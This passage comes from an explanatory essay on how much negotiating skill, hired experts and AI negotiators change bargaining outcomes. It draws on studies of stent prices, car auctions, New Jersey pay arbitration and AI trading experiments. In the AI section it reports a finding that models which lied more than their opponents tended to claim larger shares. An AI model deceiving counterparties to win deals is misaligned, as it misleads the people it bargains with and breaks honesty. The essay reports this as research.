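Even if skill accounted for all of the 79%, we could not tell from that figure how much money skill is worth. Suppose a seller's cost is 60 and its bargaining weight is either 0.4 or 0.6, depending on who negotiates. In one market the surplus is either 36 or 44. In another, where close substitutes are available, it is either 1.8 or 2.2. Skill could explain the same share of the variation in both markets, but the better negotiator earns the seller an extra 7.2 or 8.8 in the first and only 0.36 or 0.44 in the second.

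| Seller's bargaining weight | Surplus, wide range | Price, wide range | Surplus, narrow range | Price, narrow range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 36 | 74.4 | 1.8 | 60.7 |
| 0.4 | 44 | 77.6 | 2.2 | 60.9 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 81.6 | 1.8 | 61.1 |
| 0.6 | 44 | 86.4 | 2.2 | 61.3 |

Bargaining ability would account for about 80% of the variation in each market under Grennan's calculation. But replacing a weak negotiator with a strong one raises the price by 7 to 9 in the first market and by about 0.4 in the second.

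The stent market resembles the first case, because brand loyalty makes the range of possible prices very wide. Even so, the prices hospitals paid covered only part of that range, and none came close to the manufacturer's cost or the full value. For a hospital with the average added value, the lowest price anyone paid for the best-selling stent would give the manufacturer 23% of the surplus, and the highest would give it 51%.

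Comparing hospitals also leaves out anything that affects all of them. When a second manufacturer began selling a drug-coated stent in March 2004, prices for such stents fell across the market. A change like this can save every hospital money without adding to the differences between them, so the 79% does not include it.

### Bargaining power among car dealers

The stent model assumes that each side knows what a deal is worth to the other. Larsen and Zhang dropped this assumption in their study of the wholesale used-car auctions. The study covers about 131,000 cars that banks, rental companies, manufacturers and other large sellers offered to dealers.

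When both sides have secrets, nobody knows the size of the surplus, so a bargaining weight no longer has an obvious meaning. Larsen and Zhang instead measure a party's power by comparing its average gain with two benchmarks. A party scores 100% if it gains as much as it would by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and 0% if it gains only as much as it would when the other side makes one. Dealers scored 64% and sellers 62%.

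The two figures add up to more than 100% because a final offer designed to suit one side loses many worthwhile deals, and haggling saves some of them. On the same measure, each side scores 69% in the equilibrium of the Chatterjee and Samuelson game, in which both sides name a price and trade at the average. The car traders were therefore not far from the result for two equally expert bargainers, although the comparison is loose because car values are distributed differently from the values in the game.

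When the seller was a car manufacturer, its score rose above 90% and the dealers' fell to 4%. Larsen and Zhang point out that many more dealers were competing for manufacturers' cars, which explains at least part of the difference. The dealers were presumably no less skilled when they negotiated with manufacturers than with other sellers.

A dealer's advantage in selling to the public also has several sources. Li, Murry and colleagues (2025), in *Intermediaries in Decentralized Markets*, estimate that dealers get higher prices for used cars because they choose better cars, find suitable buyers more efficiently and have more bargaining power. Someone who looked only at the prices might attribute the whole difference to salesmanship.

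### Asking for a cheaper electricity contract

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by controlling who negotiates and what they say. Byrne, Martin and Nah, in *Price Discrimination by Negotiation*, hired 18 actors to phone electricity companies in Melbourne in March 2017. Every caller wanted a one-year contract for a two-bedroom flat with the same electricity use, so the cost of supplying each one should have been almost identical. The companies did not know they were in an experiment.

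The researchers randomly varied three things. Some callers were new to the city, while others already had a supplier and were thinking of switching. Some were eligible for a government subsidy for low-income people. After getting a first quote, each caller mentioned a price available elsewhere and asked for a better offer. That price was either the best one on a public comparison website or a lower one that the researchers had obtained by haggling in trial calls.

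Companies offered a discount in 93% of the 336 calls. The table shows the average savings, in Australian dollars, compared with the best price on the same company's website.

| How the customer got the price | Average saving | Saving on the annual bill |
|---|---|---|
| Telephoned and took the first quote | 1.4% | $13 |
| Mentioned another price and asked for a better offer | 4.0% | $40 |

A saving of $40 is small for the customer, but the companies had little profit to give away. Byrne and colleagues calculate that a 4% discount on a typical bill would reduce a company's profit margin from about 11% to 8%. Quotes for the same electricity ranged from about $800 to $1,400 a year, so choosing a cheaper company could save a customer far more than the average discount from haggling.

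Companies made better offers to callers who knew about lower prices and to those who seemed able to switch easily. In an earlier version of the paper, *Price Discrimination, Search, and Negotiation in an Oligopoly* (2019), Byrne, Martin and Nah note that callers whom companies first took for poor searchers could overcome this by showing they were well informed. Eligibility for the subsidy made no difference to the offers. Low-income customers in Victoria pay more for electricity, but the researchers think this is because they are less likely to shop around and bargain.

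The experiment measures the value of telephoning, knowing a competing price and asking for a discount. Most people could do all three, although many customers never do. Because the actors all followed the same scripts after four hours of training, the experiment does not measure how much talented negotiators differ from poor ones.

### Do some people do better against everyone?

Psychologists have mostly studied skill with classroom exercises that give everyone in the same role the same reservation value, so a better alternative cannot explain why one seller does better than another. But the designer also decides how wide the bargaining range is. In Kellogg's boat exercise, the most the buyer should pay was between 1.4 and 2.7 times the least the seller should accept.

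Researchers long believed that a negotiator's personal characteristics made little difference to the result. In *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein trace this view to an early review based on limited data. They combined the results of many studies and found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and numerous personality traits all helped predict how negotiations turned out.

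A trait can predict results reliably without changing them much. Suppose prices in an exercise have a standard deviation of 5, and intelligence has a correlation of 0.2 with the price a seller gets. Sellers one standard deviation above average in intelligence would get a price only 1 higher on average, and intelligence would explain 4% of the variation in prices.

Intelligence also seems to help negotiators more with creating value than with claiming it. The Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation* describes a study led by the psychologist Hillary Anger Elfenbein in which highly intelligent negotiators created more value than others but claimed slightly less of it, so their own results were not significantly better. Creative negotiators were good at finding trades between issues, but their overall scores were no higher than average.

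Measuring one trait at a time could miss a talent that no personality test captures. A more direct approach is to have each person negotiate with several partners and see whether the same people keep doing well. Elfenbein and four co-authors did this in *Are Some Negotiators Better Than Others?* (2008), using an exercise where people could both claim and create value. Stable differences between individuals accounted for 46% of the variation in their scores. Few of the traits the researchers measured explained these differences, although people who had positive beliefs about negotiation or cared more about their own result did better.

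This method still has trouble separating a person's general ability from how well they do against a particular partner, because two people cannot negotiate the same deal twice without remembering the first attempt. In *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues avoided this problem by studying twins. While two people bargained over a price, their twins separately had the same negotiation with each other. If both pairs reached similar results that the individuals' other negotiations did not predict, the cause was probably the particular combination of people. These pairing effects explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did.

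The stent records show a similar pattern, with somewhat more of the variation specific to the pair than to the individual firms. This makes it hard to treat a negotiator's skill as fixed, because an approach that works against one counterpart may fail against another. In her review of the field, *Individual differences in negotiation*, Elfenbein (2021) describes the results as relatively weak and argues that theories need to consider both negotiators' characteristics and how they affect each other.

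People can also enjoy dealing with one negotiator more than another even when both do equally well. Townsend, Kray and Delecourt (2026) found in *People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical* that women did as well economically as men, but their partners liked them more and were keener to negotiate with them again.

### First offers and training

Opening offers are one of the few tactics whose effect researchers have measured many times. A number mentioned early tends to pull the other side's judgement towards it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. A seller who opens at 95 may end up with more than one who opens at 85, even if the buyer learns nothing about the machine from either figure. In a 2006 review, the legal scholars Dan Orr and Chris Guthrie combined earlier studies and found a correlation of about 0.5 between the opening figure and the final result,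 which means that opening figures accounted for about a quarter of the variation in results. The effect was weaker when negotiators had more information about what they were bargaining over.

The setting can also change how strongly an opening offer affects people. In an experiment in *Precious Property or Magnificent Money*, people bartering goods made lower counteroffers than people paying with money, and moved less towards the other side's first offer. The barterers conceded as the negotiation went on, but the gap between the two groups remained until the end. The difference between money and barter accounted for about 4.5% of the variation that other parts of the experiment did not explain.

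Anchoring does not push a deal outside the bargaining range when the other side knows its own interests, and a seller who opens at 150 may convince the buyer that talking is a waste of time. The tactic works best against people who are unsure of the value, who also benefit most from information about prices.

Training can improve results, though some of the clearest evidence is about creating value rather than claiming it. Janice Nadler, Leigh Thompson and Leaf Van Boven compared several teaching methods in *Learning Negotiation Skills* (2003). People who had watched skilled negotiators, or had compared two examples of the same principle, reached deals better for both sides than those reached by people who had only practised.

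Hospitals also appear to have learned from experience. In the stent records, the relative bargaining ability of hospitals near the bottom (the 10th percentile) rose by an average of 11% a year, compared with 4% for those near the top. Grennan thinks the hospitals with the worst deals were learning to negotiate better, because it is hard to see why changes at the manufacturers would have helped those hospitals most.

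## What does expert advice add, and what if both sides have it?

People who lack negotiating skill can hire someone who has it. In *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents*, Ashenfelter and Dahl (2012) studied how much this helped in disputes over police and firefighter pay in New Jersey. The experts were usually lawyers. In some cases neither side hired one, and in others one or both sides did, so we can compare the results.

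### Police pay in New Jersey

New Jersey did not allow its police officers and firefighters to strike. From 1978 to 1995, pay disputes they could not settle with their employers normally went to *final-offer arbitration*, in which each side submits a final offer and an arbitrator must choose one of the two. The state sent both sides the same list of seven arbitrators, and each side crossed out three names and ranked the other four. An arbitrator known to favour unions or employers would have received few cases. Ashenfelter and Dahl found no significant differences between individual arbitrators.

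The win rates below come from more than 800 cases, and the gaps between offers from the 620 with full records.

| Who hired an expert | Cases the employer won | Median gap between the final offers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 41% | 2.1 percentage points |
| Only the employer | 71% | 1.6 percentage points |
| Only the union | 19% | 2.0 percentage points |
| Both sides | 45% | 1.5 percentage points |

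When the union had no expert, employers that hired one won 30 percentage points more often than employers that did not. When the employer had no expert, unions won 81% of cases with one and 59% without. But when both sides had experts, the employer's win rate was not significantly different from the rate when neither did. Ashenfelter and Dahl describe this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, because each side gains by hiring an expert whatever the other does, but if both hire one, both are worse off than if neither had, since they pay the fees without significantly changing how often they win.

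The two offers typically differed by only 1.5 to 2 percentage points of pay. If the offers themselves did not change, a 30-percentage-point improvement in an employer's chance of winning saved it about half a percentage point of pay on average. That could still easily justify the legal fees, which were around $5,000 a case for the union and up to $15,000 for the employer. In the 1980s, a permanent 1% raise for one officer was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 in total, so half a percentage point for 30 officers was worth $30,000 to $45,000.

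A side with an expert might also be able to make a bolder offer. Suppose the arbitrator first decides what raise would be fair and then picks the closer offer. If 5% seems fair, the employer wins with an offer of 4% against the union's 7%. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) uses this model to estimate that a union's expert raised the arbitrator's idea of a fair raise by about 2.1 percentage points, and that an employer's expert lowered it by about 2.5. In theory, a side could shift its offer by the same amount and win as often as before. These estimates are several times larger than half a percentage point, but they are probably too high if the records of the offers contain errors.

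Arbitration also differs from ordinary bargaining because neither side can refuse the result. An expert at arbitration must persuade the arbitrator, while a negotiator must usually persuade the other party. Arbitration and bargaining are still connected, since the award each side expects from an arbitrator is its alternative to settling beforehand.

### Did the experts cause the difference?

The parties chose whether to hire an expert, so those who did may have had stronger cases. If lawyers refused hopeless cases, their clients would win more often even if the lawyers contributed nothing. Ashenfelter and Dahl acknowledge that such selection would bias their estimates. They found similar effects after allowing for the year, the size of the town and the offers. In 171 cases where the union used the same very experienced representative, employers still did better with an expert of their own.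 None of these checks directly measures the strength of a case.

Selection is probably a smaller problem for pay disputes than for many other disputes. A lawyer in a pay dispute can strengthen the case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer, whereas the facts of a dismissal or a custody battle are largely fixed before anyone calls a lawyer.

Changes over time also suggest that experts mattered. Both sides used them in 31% of cases in 1978 and 82% by the end of the period. Most of the change came from employers, who had initially hired experts much less often than unions did. Among employers that had faced a union's expert without one of their own, those that lost were about 26 percentage points more likely to hire one the next time than those that won. For every 10-point rise in employers' use of experts relative to unions', the share of cases employers won rose by 4.7 points.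 This is harder to explain by supposing that only employers with strong cases hired experts, but the estimate is based on just 18 annual figures.

Randomised trials avoid the selection problem by offering lawyers to people at random. Ashenfelter and colleagues cite one in which tenants who were offered lawyers had significantly fewer adverse outcomes, and another that found a modest improvement in appeals to administrative judges. These trials support the claim that legal help benefits the side that gets it, but they did not test what happens when both sides get it.

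The New Jersey records are also selected in another way, because they include only disputes that the two sides failed to settle. They leave out any excellent settlement that an expert secured before arbitration, so they could miss some of what experts contribute as negotiators.

An expert might have helped by arguing the case well or by telling the client what award to expect. Ashenfelter and Dahl show that either is consistent with an advantage that disappears when both sides have experts. Some evidence suggests experts also corrected mistakes. In the first six years, the gap between the two offers was about 0.6 percentage points smaller when the employer had a lawyer, which suggests employers without one were making unrealistically low offers. In later years a lawyer made no difference to the gap, perhaps because employers had learned what arbitrators would accept.

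### Lawyers in other disputes

Ashenfelter and colleagues found a similar pattern in other researchers' data on three kinds of dispute.

| Result | Neither side has a lawyer | Only the first side | Only the second side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union (first side) wins a dismissal case against an employer | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Share of a claim awarded to a plaintiff (first side) in Pittsburgh | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
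| Mother (first side) gets custody in two California counties | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

By the Pittsburgh figures, a plaintiff whose lawyer takes a third of the award would keep about 43% of the claim after fees when both sides have lawyers, compared with 60% when neither does. A plaintiff without a lawyer risks getting only 24% if the other side has one.

The custody figures are a less reliable measure of what lawyers achieve. Nearly all the mothers wanted custody, but many fathers may not have, and the fathers who hired lawyers were probably the ones who cared most about getting it. That could explain why mothers did worse when both parents had lawyers than when neither did.

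### Stronger and weaker AI negotiators

AI models can now do some of the work of a hired expert, and researchers can assign them at random. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a December 2025 experiment in which the AI company's own models, called Claude, traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The models then negotiated with each other without consulting anyone, so they acted as delegates rather than advisers.

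Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every employee had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Only one run was real, and it was one of the all-Opus runs. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees did not know which run was real or that the models differed.

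Anthropic compared sales of the same items across runs and estimated that the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial given a median price of $12 and a mean of about $20. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. People with the stronger model also completed about two more deals each.

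The estimates imply that the advantage almost disappears when both sides have the stronger model. It raises the price by $2.68 when the seller has it and lowers it by $2.45 when the buyer does, so the price would be only about 23 cents higher than between two weak models. This is close to what happened with lawyers in New Jersey, although the AI models had no arbitrator to persuade.

The average price was $24.18 when a strong seller met a weak buyer and $18.63 when both were strong. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of giving the buyer a stronger model, so some of it probably reflects differences in what was sold. Even the estimates for the same item could be slightly too high, because the stronger model may have been better at finding promising buyers and sellers.

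The people with weaker representation did not seem to notice, and they rated their deals almost exactly as fair as other people rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who do not know they are losing money have little reason to look for a better negotiator, and New Jersey's employers took years to learn that they needed one.

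### What the client tells the negotiator

Some employees in Project Deal told their models to negotiate hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more to begin with. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the instructions had no significant effect on the sale price. Aggressive buyers did not pay less, and aggressive sellers were no more likely to find a buyer.

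Instructions mattered more in a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). The 253 entrants each wrote instructions for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the resulting negotiators played about 120,000 games against each other. Those told to be warm reached agreement more often but claimed less in each deal, while those told to be dominant claimed more. The entrants had time to test and refine their instructions, which may explain why the instructions had more effect than a few words in a ten-minute interview.

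Telling a model how patient to be can have an even larger effect. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied AI models bargaining over supply contracts when each side had private information. They separated the client's real cost of delay from the patience the model was told to show. Instructed patience accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that their analysis explained. This fits Rubinstein's theory, in which patience determines the split, except that a client can change the instruction at will. The best setting depended on the model and on which side it represented.

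Fixed instructions can make a delegate's refusals believable, but holding out delays agreement. Liang and Xu's models reached agreement in 98.9% of cases, but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in their theoretical benchmark. The delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the surplus the two sides could have shared.

### AI against trained people

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how far an AI can outperform a capable human. Business students negotiated with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course at an elite American university. In the first exercise, the student was selling a property and price was the only issue. GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus in 68 completed deals. A buyer who did equally well in the machine sale would pay about 75.9 instead of the 80 that an even split gives.

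This result may not be entirely due to skill, because the students always played the seller. If sellers usually do worse than buyers in this exercise, an equally skilled human buyer would also have taken more than half.

In a second exercise, students negotiated seven terms of a job offer with GPT-5, and the students could play either side. Their teachers had coached them on this kind of negotiation just beforehand. The students took 53.8% of the surplus on average, which was not significantly different from half, so GPT-5's advantage over trained people did not carry over to this more complicated deal. GPT-5 may still have been better at creating value. When two copies of it negotiated with each other in a similar exercise, their joint gain averaged 0.960 on a scale adjusted for the size of the problem, compared with 0.874 for pairs of students.

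In the same study, some models received extra help tracking what the other side wanted and planning their next moves. The weaker models improved a great deal and the strongest hardly improved at all, so a simple addition closed much of the gap between them. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share, and models with better reputations tended to take a smaller one. A negotiator that expects to meet the same people again might do worse in the long run by copying the highest scorers.

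In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more than 30 models in over 5,000 games. More capable models increased the total gain but also extracted more from weaker opponents. Across the range of ability in current models, play changed from roughly fair to exploitative. Differences in ability mattered less consistently in a treaty-bargaining game than in games about dividing items or setting a shared budget. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help it.

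General ability is also an imperfect guide to negotiating ability. Liang and Xu found that a model's developer was a more reliable predictor of which side would gain than the model's rank was. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models, including several newer than those in Project Deal. Among those that almost always reached a deal when one was possible, scores for surplus obtained ranged from 0.522 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6. Every model did worse when the other side gave informative hints about its position, and the leading models' estimates of that position did not improve over ten rounds. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that AI models could usually work out what the other side wanted but failed to use this to trade concessions over several turns.

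These weaknesses seem correctable. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a medium-sized model that practised bargaining and received rewards based on how well it did. After this training, it extracted more than twice the surplus that much larger general-purpose models did, including a version of GPT-5.4. Results from general-purpose models may therefore greatly underestimate what a specialised AI negotiator can do. But no negotiator can get more than the whole surplus, so one that already gets 60% can increase its gain by at most two thirds.

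### When people can edit the advice

In most of these experiments, the AI negotiated by itself instead of advising a person. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements by giving 243 people access to the same AI model in different roles.

They used a trading game from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Three players start with chips of several colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value, between 10 cents and $1, for a chip of each other colour. The players take turns proposing swaps, which the other two can accept or refuse, and the game ends after nine turns. In Qian and colleagues' own experiment, human groups playing with three colours achieved 59% of the possible gains on average. A program that calculated which trades the others would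 accept did considerably better, so human players have plenty of room to improve.

Each person in the new experiment played with three kinds of help, in random order. The *adviser* recommended a move, the *coach* commented on a move the person had drafted, and the *delegate* moved on the person's behalf. Everyone in a group had the same kind of help and could decide on each turn whether to use it.

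| Help available | Group's share of the possible surplus | Change from no AI | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.537 | – | 21% |
| Adviser | 0.543 | +0.006 | 44% |
| Coach | 0.563 | +0.026 | 15% |
| Delegate | 0.621 | +0.084 | 19% |

People liked the adviser best, but it hardly improved their results. Only the delegate's improvement was statistically significant at first, and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons.

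Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the difference to what people did with the AI's proposals. The AI tended to suggest large, uneven swaps that greatly benefited the person receiving the offer. The delegate sent these unchanged. People with an adviser often made them more conventional or sent their own offers instead, and people with a coach usually kept their first draft even when the AI recommended something else.

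Editing an AI's suggested offer can reduce the total gain. Suppose a red chip is worth 20 cents to you and 60 cents to another player. An AI suggests offering nine red chips for four green ones, which would gain you 20 cents and the other player $3.40. This looks far too generous, so you offer four red chips for four green ones, and the other player accepts. You gain $1.20 and the other player gains 40 cents, so the total falls from $3.60 to $1.60.

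Editing the advice could lower the group's average gain and still benefit the person who edited it. The experiment measured the average gain of groups in which everyone had access to help, so we can't tell from it whether people who edited the advice hurt their own results. An adviser that aimed only at its client's gain might have made different suggestions, and the client might have had less reason to change them.

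Editing also may not explain the whole difference. People asked the adviser for help with about 55% of their offers and sent its suggestion unchanged about 71% of the time, so roughly 39% of the offers in those games came straight from the AI, compared with 49% in the delegate games. If all the AI's offers had been equally valuable, the adviser should have achieved about four fifths of the delegate's improvement, or +0.067, but it achieved +0.006. People may have changed the best offers most often, as the researchers' explanation implies. But each estimate has a standard error of 0.04, so chance could account for much of the shortfall.

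The people in this experiment had less reason to trust the AI than a regular user might. The instructions did not mention that it played better than people do, and each person used each kind of help in only one short game. Those who trusted AI more beforehand used it more. Someone who had watched an adviser succeed in dozens of negotiations would probably overrule it less.

There was no sign that people with the delegate gained at the expense of people without it. In the delegate groups, players who never used the AI to make an offer did slightly better than those who did, and about 22% better than players in groups with no AI, although this result was not significant after correction either. Good offers also benefit the people who receive them. A controller who wanted power over others would instruct an adviser differently and would not normally offer it to everyone else.

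### Advice for one side only

Trials that give AI advice to only one side more closely resemble an oracle with a single controller. In *When AI Joins the Table*, Rana (2025) tested this with 120 senior executives who negotiated the sale of a collection of law books. After two and a half hours of training, the AI-assisted executives could consult the AI during an hour of preparation and one three-minute break, but it never communicated with the other side.

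Buyers did 48.2% better than their counterparts when only the buyer had help, and sellers did 40.6% better when only the seller had it. If "counterparts" means the people on the other side of the same deals, the assisted buyers took about 60% of the total gain and the assisted sellers about 58%, close to GPT-5's share against the business students. Each version of the experiment ran only 15 times, so the true effects could be much larger or smaller.

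Two other projects study how to deliver the advice. *ACE* (2024) is an AI coach that points out a person's mistakes in a practice negotiation, and its feedback significantly improved people's performance in a second one. The coaching happens before the talks start, so the person doesn't need to consult anyone at the table.

Deng (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, registered a larger trial in which buyers contact real sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. The plan covers 2,000 contacts and compares buyers who have no AI help, buyers who get only information from an AI, buyers who must send the AI's messages unchanged, and buyers who can edit them. Because the sellers get no help from the experimenters, comparing the last two groups can show whether editing leaves the buyer worse off, which the chip game could not.

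Rana also tested negotiations in which both sides had advice. The difference between their gains fell to 2.2%, and their joint gains were 84.4% higher than when neither side had help, because the sale involved several issues and the assisted executives shared more information and found more creative solutions. In New Jersey, where the two sides were mostly fighting over a single number, both paid for experts and got the same result as if neither had hired one. A second adviser can therefore benefit both clients when they have more than a price to settle.

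## Can a strategist change the alternatives or enlarge the deal?

A negotiator who cannot get a better price from a buyer may still be able to add another issue to the talks, find another buyer, or change what the first buyer would do without a deal. Any of these moves can change the bargaining range and therefore how much skill at the table can achieve.

### Trading across issues

Suppose two firms, A and B, are starting a joint venture and must divide control of its research and its sales. Control of research is worth 70 to A and 30 to B, while control of sales is worth 30 to A and 70 to B. Without a deal, both get nothing. If they share control of both equally, each gets 35 + 15 = 50, but if A takes research and B takes sales, each gets 70. Negotiators call this kind of exchange *logrolling*.

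They can't reach a higher total than 140, because each issue has gone to the side that values it more. From there, A can gain only by taking some control of sales from B, and B loses about 2.3 points for every point A gains. The deal is on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of deals that can't be made better for one side without making them worse for the other.

Finding the trade increases the total, but not always the most that A could get. If B had no alternative, A could in principle take both issues and get 100 without knowing B's priorities. The trade is more useful to A when B has a good alternative, because A must then give B something and can give up what it values least.

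| What B gets without a deal | Most A can get if both issues are divided in the same proportion | Most A can get by trading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 60 | 83 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 |
| 90 | 10 | 23 |

Negotiators often miss chances to enlarge the deal. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found two errors. Some negotiators assume that they must lose whatever the other side gains. Others fail to notice that both sides want the same thing. A recruit and an employer might both prefer a June start, for example, but settle on August because each thinks the other wants to wait. Negotiators who learned about the other side's interests early in the talks earned more than those who learned later.

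Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that lose-lose agreements, which are worse for both sides than another available deal, are widespread. People sometimes accepted them even when they knew their interests were compatible.

More issues create more possible trades but make them harder to find. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, asked 32 people to negotiate a flat rental with an AI landlord. They varied the number of issues from one to seven. Each issue had seven options, so seven issues allowed 823,543 contracts. The tenants' payoffs held steady up to three issues and then fell sharply.

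One of the issues was which utilities the rent would include. The middle option was worth 55 points to the tenant and 65 to the landlord, for a total of 120. Including all utilities and cleaning was worth 100 and 35, for a total of 135, and no other option had a higher total. But the landlord would lose 30 points by switching from the middle option and would have to gain at least that much on another issue.

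Parmar and Silpasuwanchai also tested a display that estimated, after each offer, which agreements the AI landlord was likely to accept. The display kept the tenants' payoffs stable as the number of issues grew, without shifting value between the sides. This fits the results for Rana's executives, whose joint gains rose when both sides had AI advice.

To find trades, each side usually has to reveal its priorities, which is risky when they do not trust each other. *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) identifies offers that cover several issues at once as a way for such negotiators to reach joint gains. In the joint venture, A could offer B a choice of two packages. In the first, A takes all of research and none of sales. In the second, A takes all of sales and 57% of research. Both are worth 70 to A, but B gets 70 from the first and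 only 13 from the second. B's choice shows A what B values, and B has no reason to choose dishonestly if it expects the choice to be final.

An adviser could design these packages without meeting B, but the client still needs the authority to trade every issue in them. A sales manager who may discuss only the price lacks that authority. If one side delivers its half of the bargain months before the other, the client also needs a contract or some reason for trust. B will agree to a package only if it gains from it.

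### Arranging the negotiation

A seller can sometimes get more by changing who takes part than by arguing well. In *3-D Negotiation* (2003), Lax and Sebenius draw on an analysis of hundreds of negotiations to describe three kinds of barrier to a good deal. These barriers can lie in tactics at the table, in the design of the deal, which covers trades like the one above, or in what they call the *setup*. In *When Auctions Met Negotiations*, Lax lists the elements of the setup as the parties, the issues, the interests that seem to be at stake, each side's no-deal alternatives, the order of events, and the rules about who learns what.

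The machine sale, where the two firms would settle on 80 by themselves, shows what a change in the setup is worth. Suppose the seller looks for rival bidders, whose values are equally likely to be anything from 60 to 100. If the buyer knows the rivals' values, the outside option principle gives a price equal to the higher of 80 and the best rival's value.

| Rival bidders the seller finds | Average price |
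|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 85.0 |
| 2 | 88.3 |
| 3 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 96.4 |

The first rival adds 5 to the average price and the third adds only 2.3, so a seller that has to pay to find bidders should stop searching fairly soon. All these prices are still within the original range. But if the seller finds a firm that would pay 160, splitting the gains evenly with that firm gives a price of 110, which the seller could not have got from the first buyer with any tactic.

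The order of meetings can also matter. A seller that visits its keenest buyer first can only speculate about other offers. If it visits a rival buyer first and brings a written bid of 90 to the keenest buyer, that buyer has to match it.

A negotiator can play bidders off against each other only up to a point. Talamàs (2019), in *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options*, imagines business graduates who tell Wall Street firms that they deserve a certain wage because Main Street firms pay it, and then tell Main Street firms that they deserve it because Wall Street pays it. In his theory this circular argument fails, because each party gets the most it can justify in bargaining with some partner without mentioning its own outside option. At least one of the bids must therefore be justifiable without pointing to another.

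A strategist can also weaken the other side's alternative. Suppose the buyer could get a similar machine elsewhere for 70, so the seller can't charge more than 70. The seller could buy that machine and resell it to someone else for 62. It would lose 8 on the resale but then sell its own machine for 80 instead of 70, and come out 2 ahead. Competition law may forbid this, particularly if the seller already dominates its market.

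The buyer can still refuse any deal that is worse than its alternative, but this protects it less now that its alternative is worse.

Lax and Sebenius's consulting firm, Lax Sebenius, tells clients that they can succeed without great tactics if they get the setup and the sequence right. The firm sells this kind of advice, and its cases cannot show how the same deals would have gone with a different setup. The calculations above at least make the claim plausible, but they also show why advice alone is not enough. Somebody has to approach the bidders an adviser recommends, and removing a competing machine from the market costs 70 in cash.

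### Inventing an alternative

A new technology can change what a party could do without a deal. Talamàs gives the example of a city where chefs and cooks look for business partners among maîtres (high-end restaurant managers) and ordinary managers. A chef and a maître together earn 100, a chef and a manager 80, a cook and a maître 60, and a cook and a manager 50. When the risk of losing an opportunity by waiting is very small, chefs and maîtres get 50 each, managers get 30 and cooks get 20.

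He mentions that chefs would have a stronger bargaining position if they could deliver food directly to customers. Suppose a chef who failed to find a partner could earn 20 this way. His rule then gives the results below.

| | Before delivery | After delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Chefs | 50 | 60 |
| Maîtres | 50 | 40 |
| Managers | 30 | 25 |
| Cooks | 20 | 25 |

Chefs still work with maîtres and nobody delivers food, but chefs now take 10 more from each partnership. Managers lose because chefs now demand too much to be a useful alternative, and cooks gain because managers need them more. An invention can therefore change the terms for people who never use it and do not bargain with its owner.

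An AI adviser that can do research might supply such inventions. In February 2026, OpenAI described a project in which GPT-5, since overtaken by newer models, worked on making proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran them in its robotic laboratory, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next batch. After six rounds and about 36,000 reactions, the cost of making one protein had fallen from $698 to $422 a gram.

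OpenAI did not study bargaining, so the effect on a negotiation is an inference. Suppose a research institute values this protein at $900 a gram and a supplier can make it for $300. If both are equally patient, they settle on $600. Under the outside option principle, being able to make the protein itself for $698 does not change the price the institute pays. Once it can make the protein for $422, the supplier has to match that figure, and the institute saves $178 a gram without negotiating any better.

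The institute would need access to a laboratory as well as the recipe. According to Scientific American, GPT-5 sent its designs from San Francisco to Ginkgo's machines in Boston, and people had to intervene at some points. Without a laboratory, a client could not have tested the designs or convinced a supplier that they worked. The supplier can also respond, for example by using the same method to cut its own costs. But unlike most of the moves described above, an invention does not require the other side's agreement, and it can leave a seller worse off even if the seller knows its own interests perfectly.

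### Buying a committee for three cents

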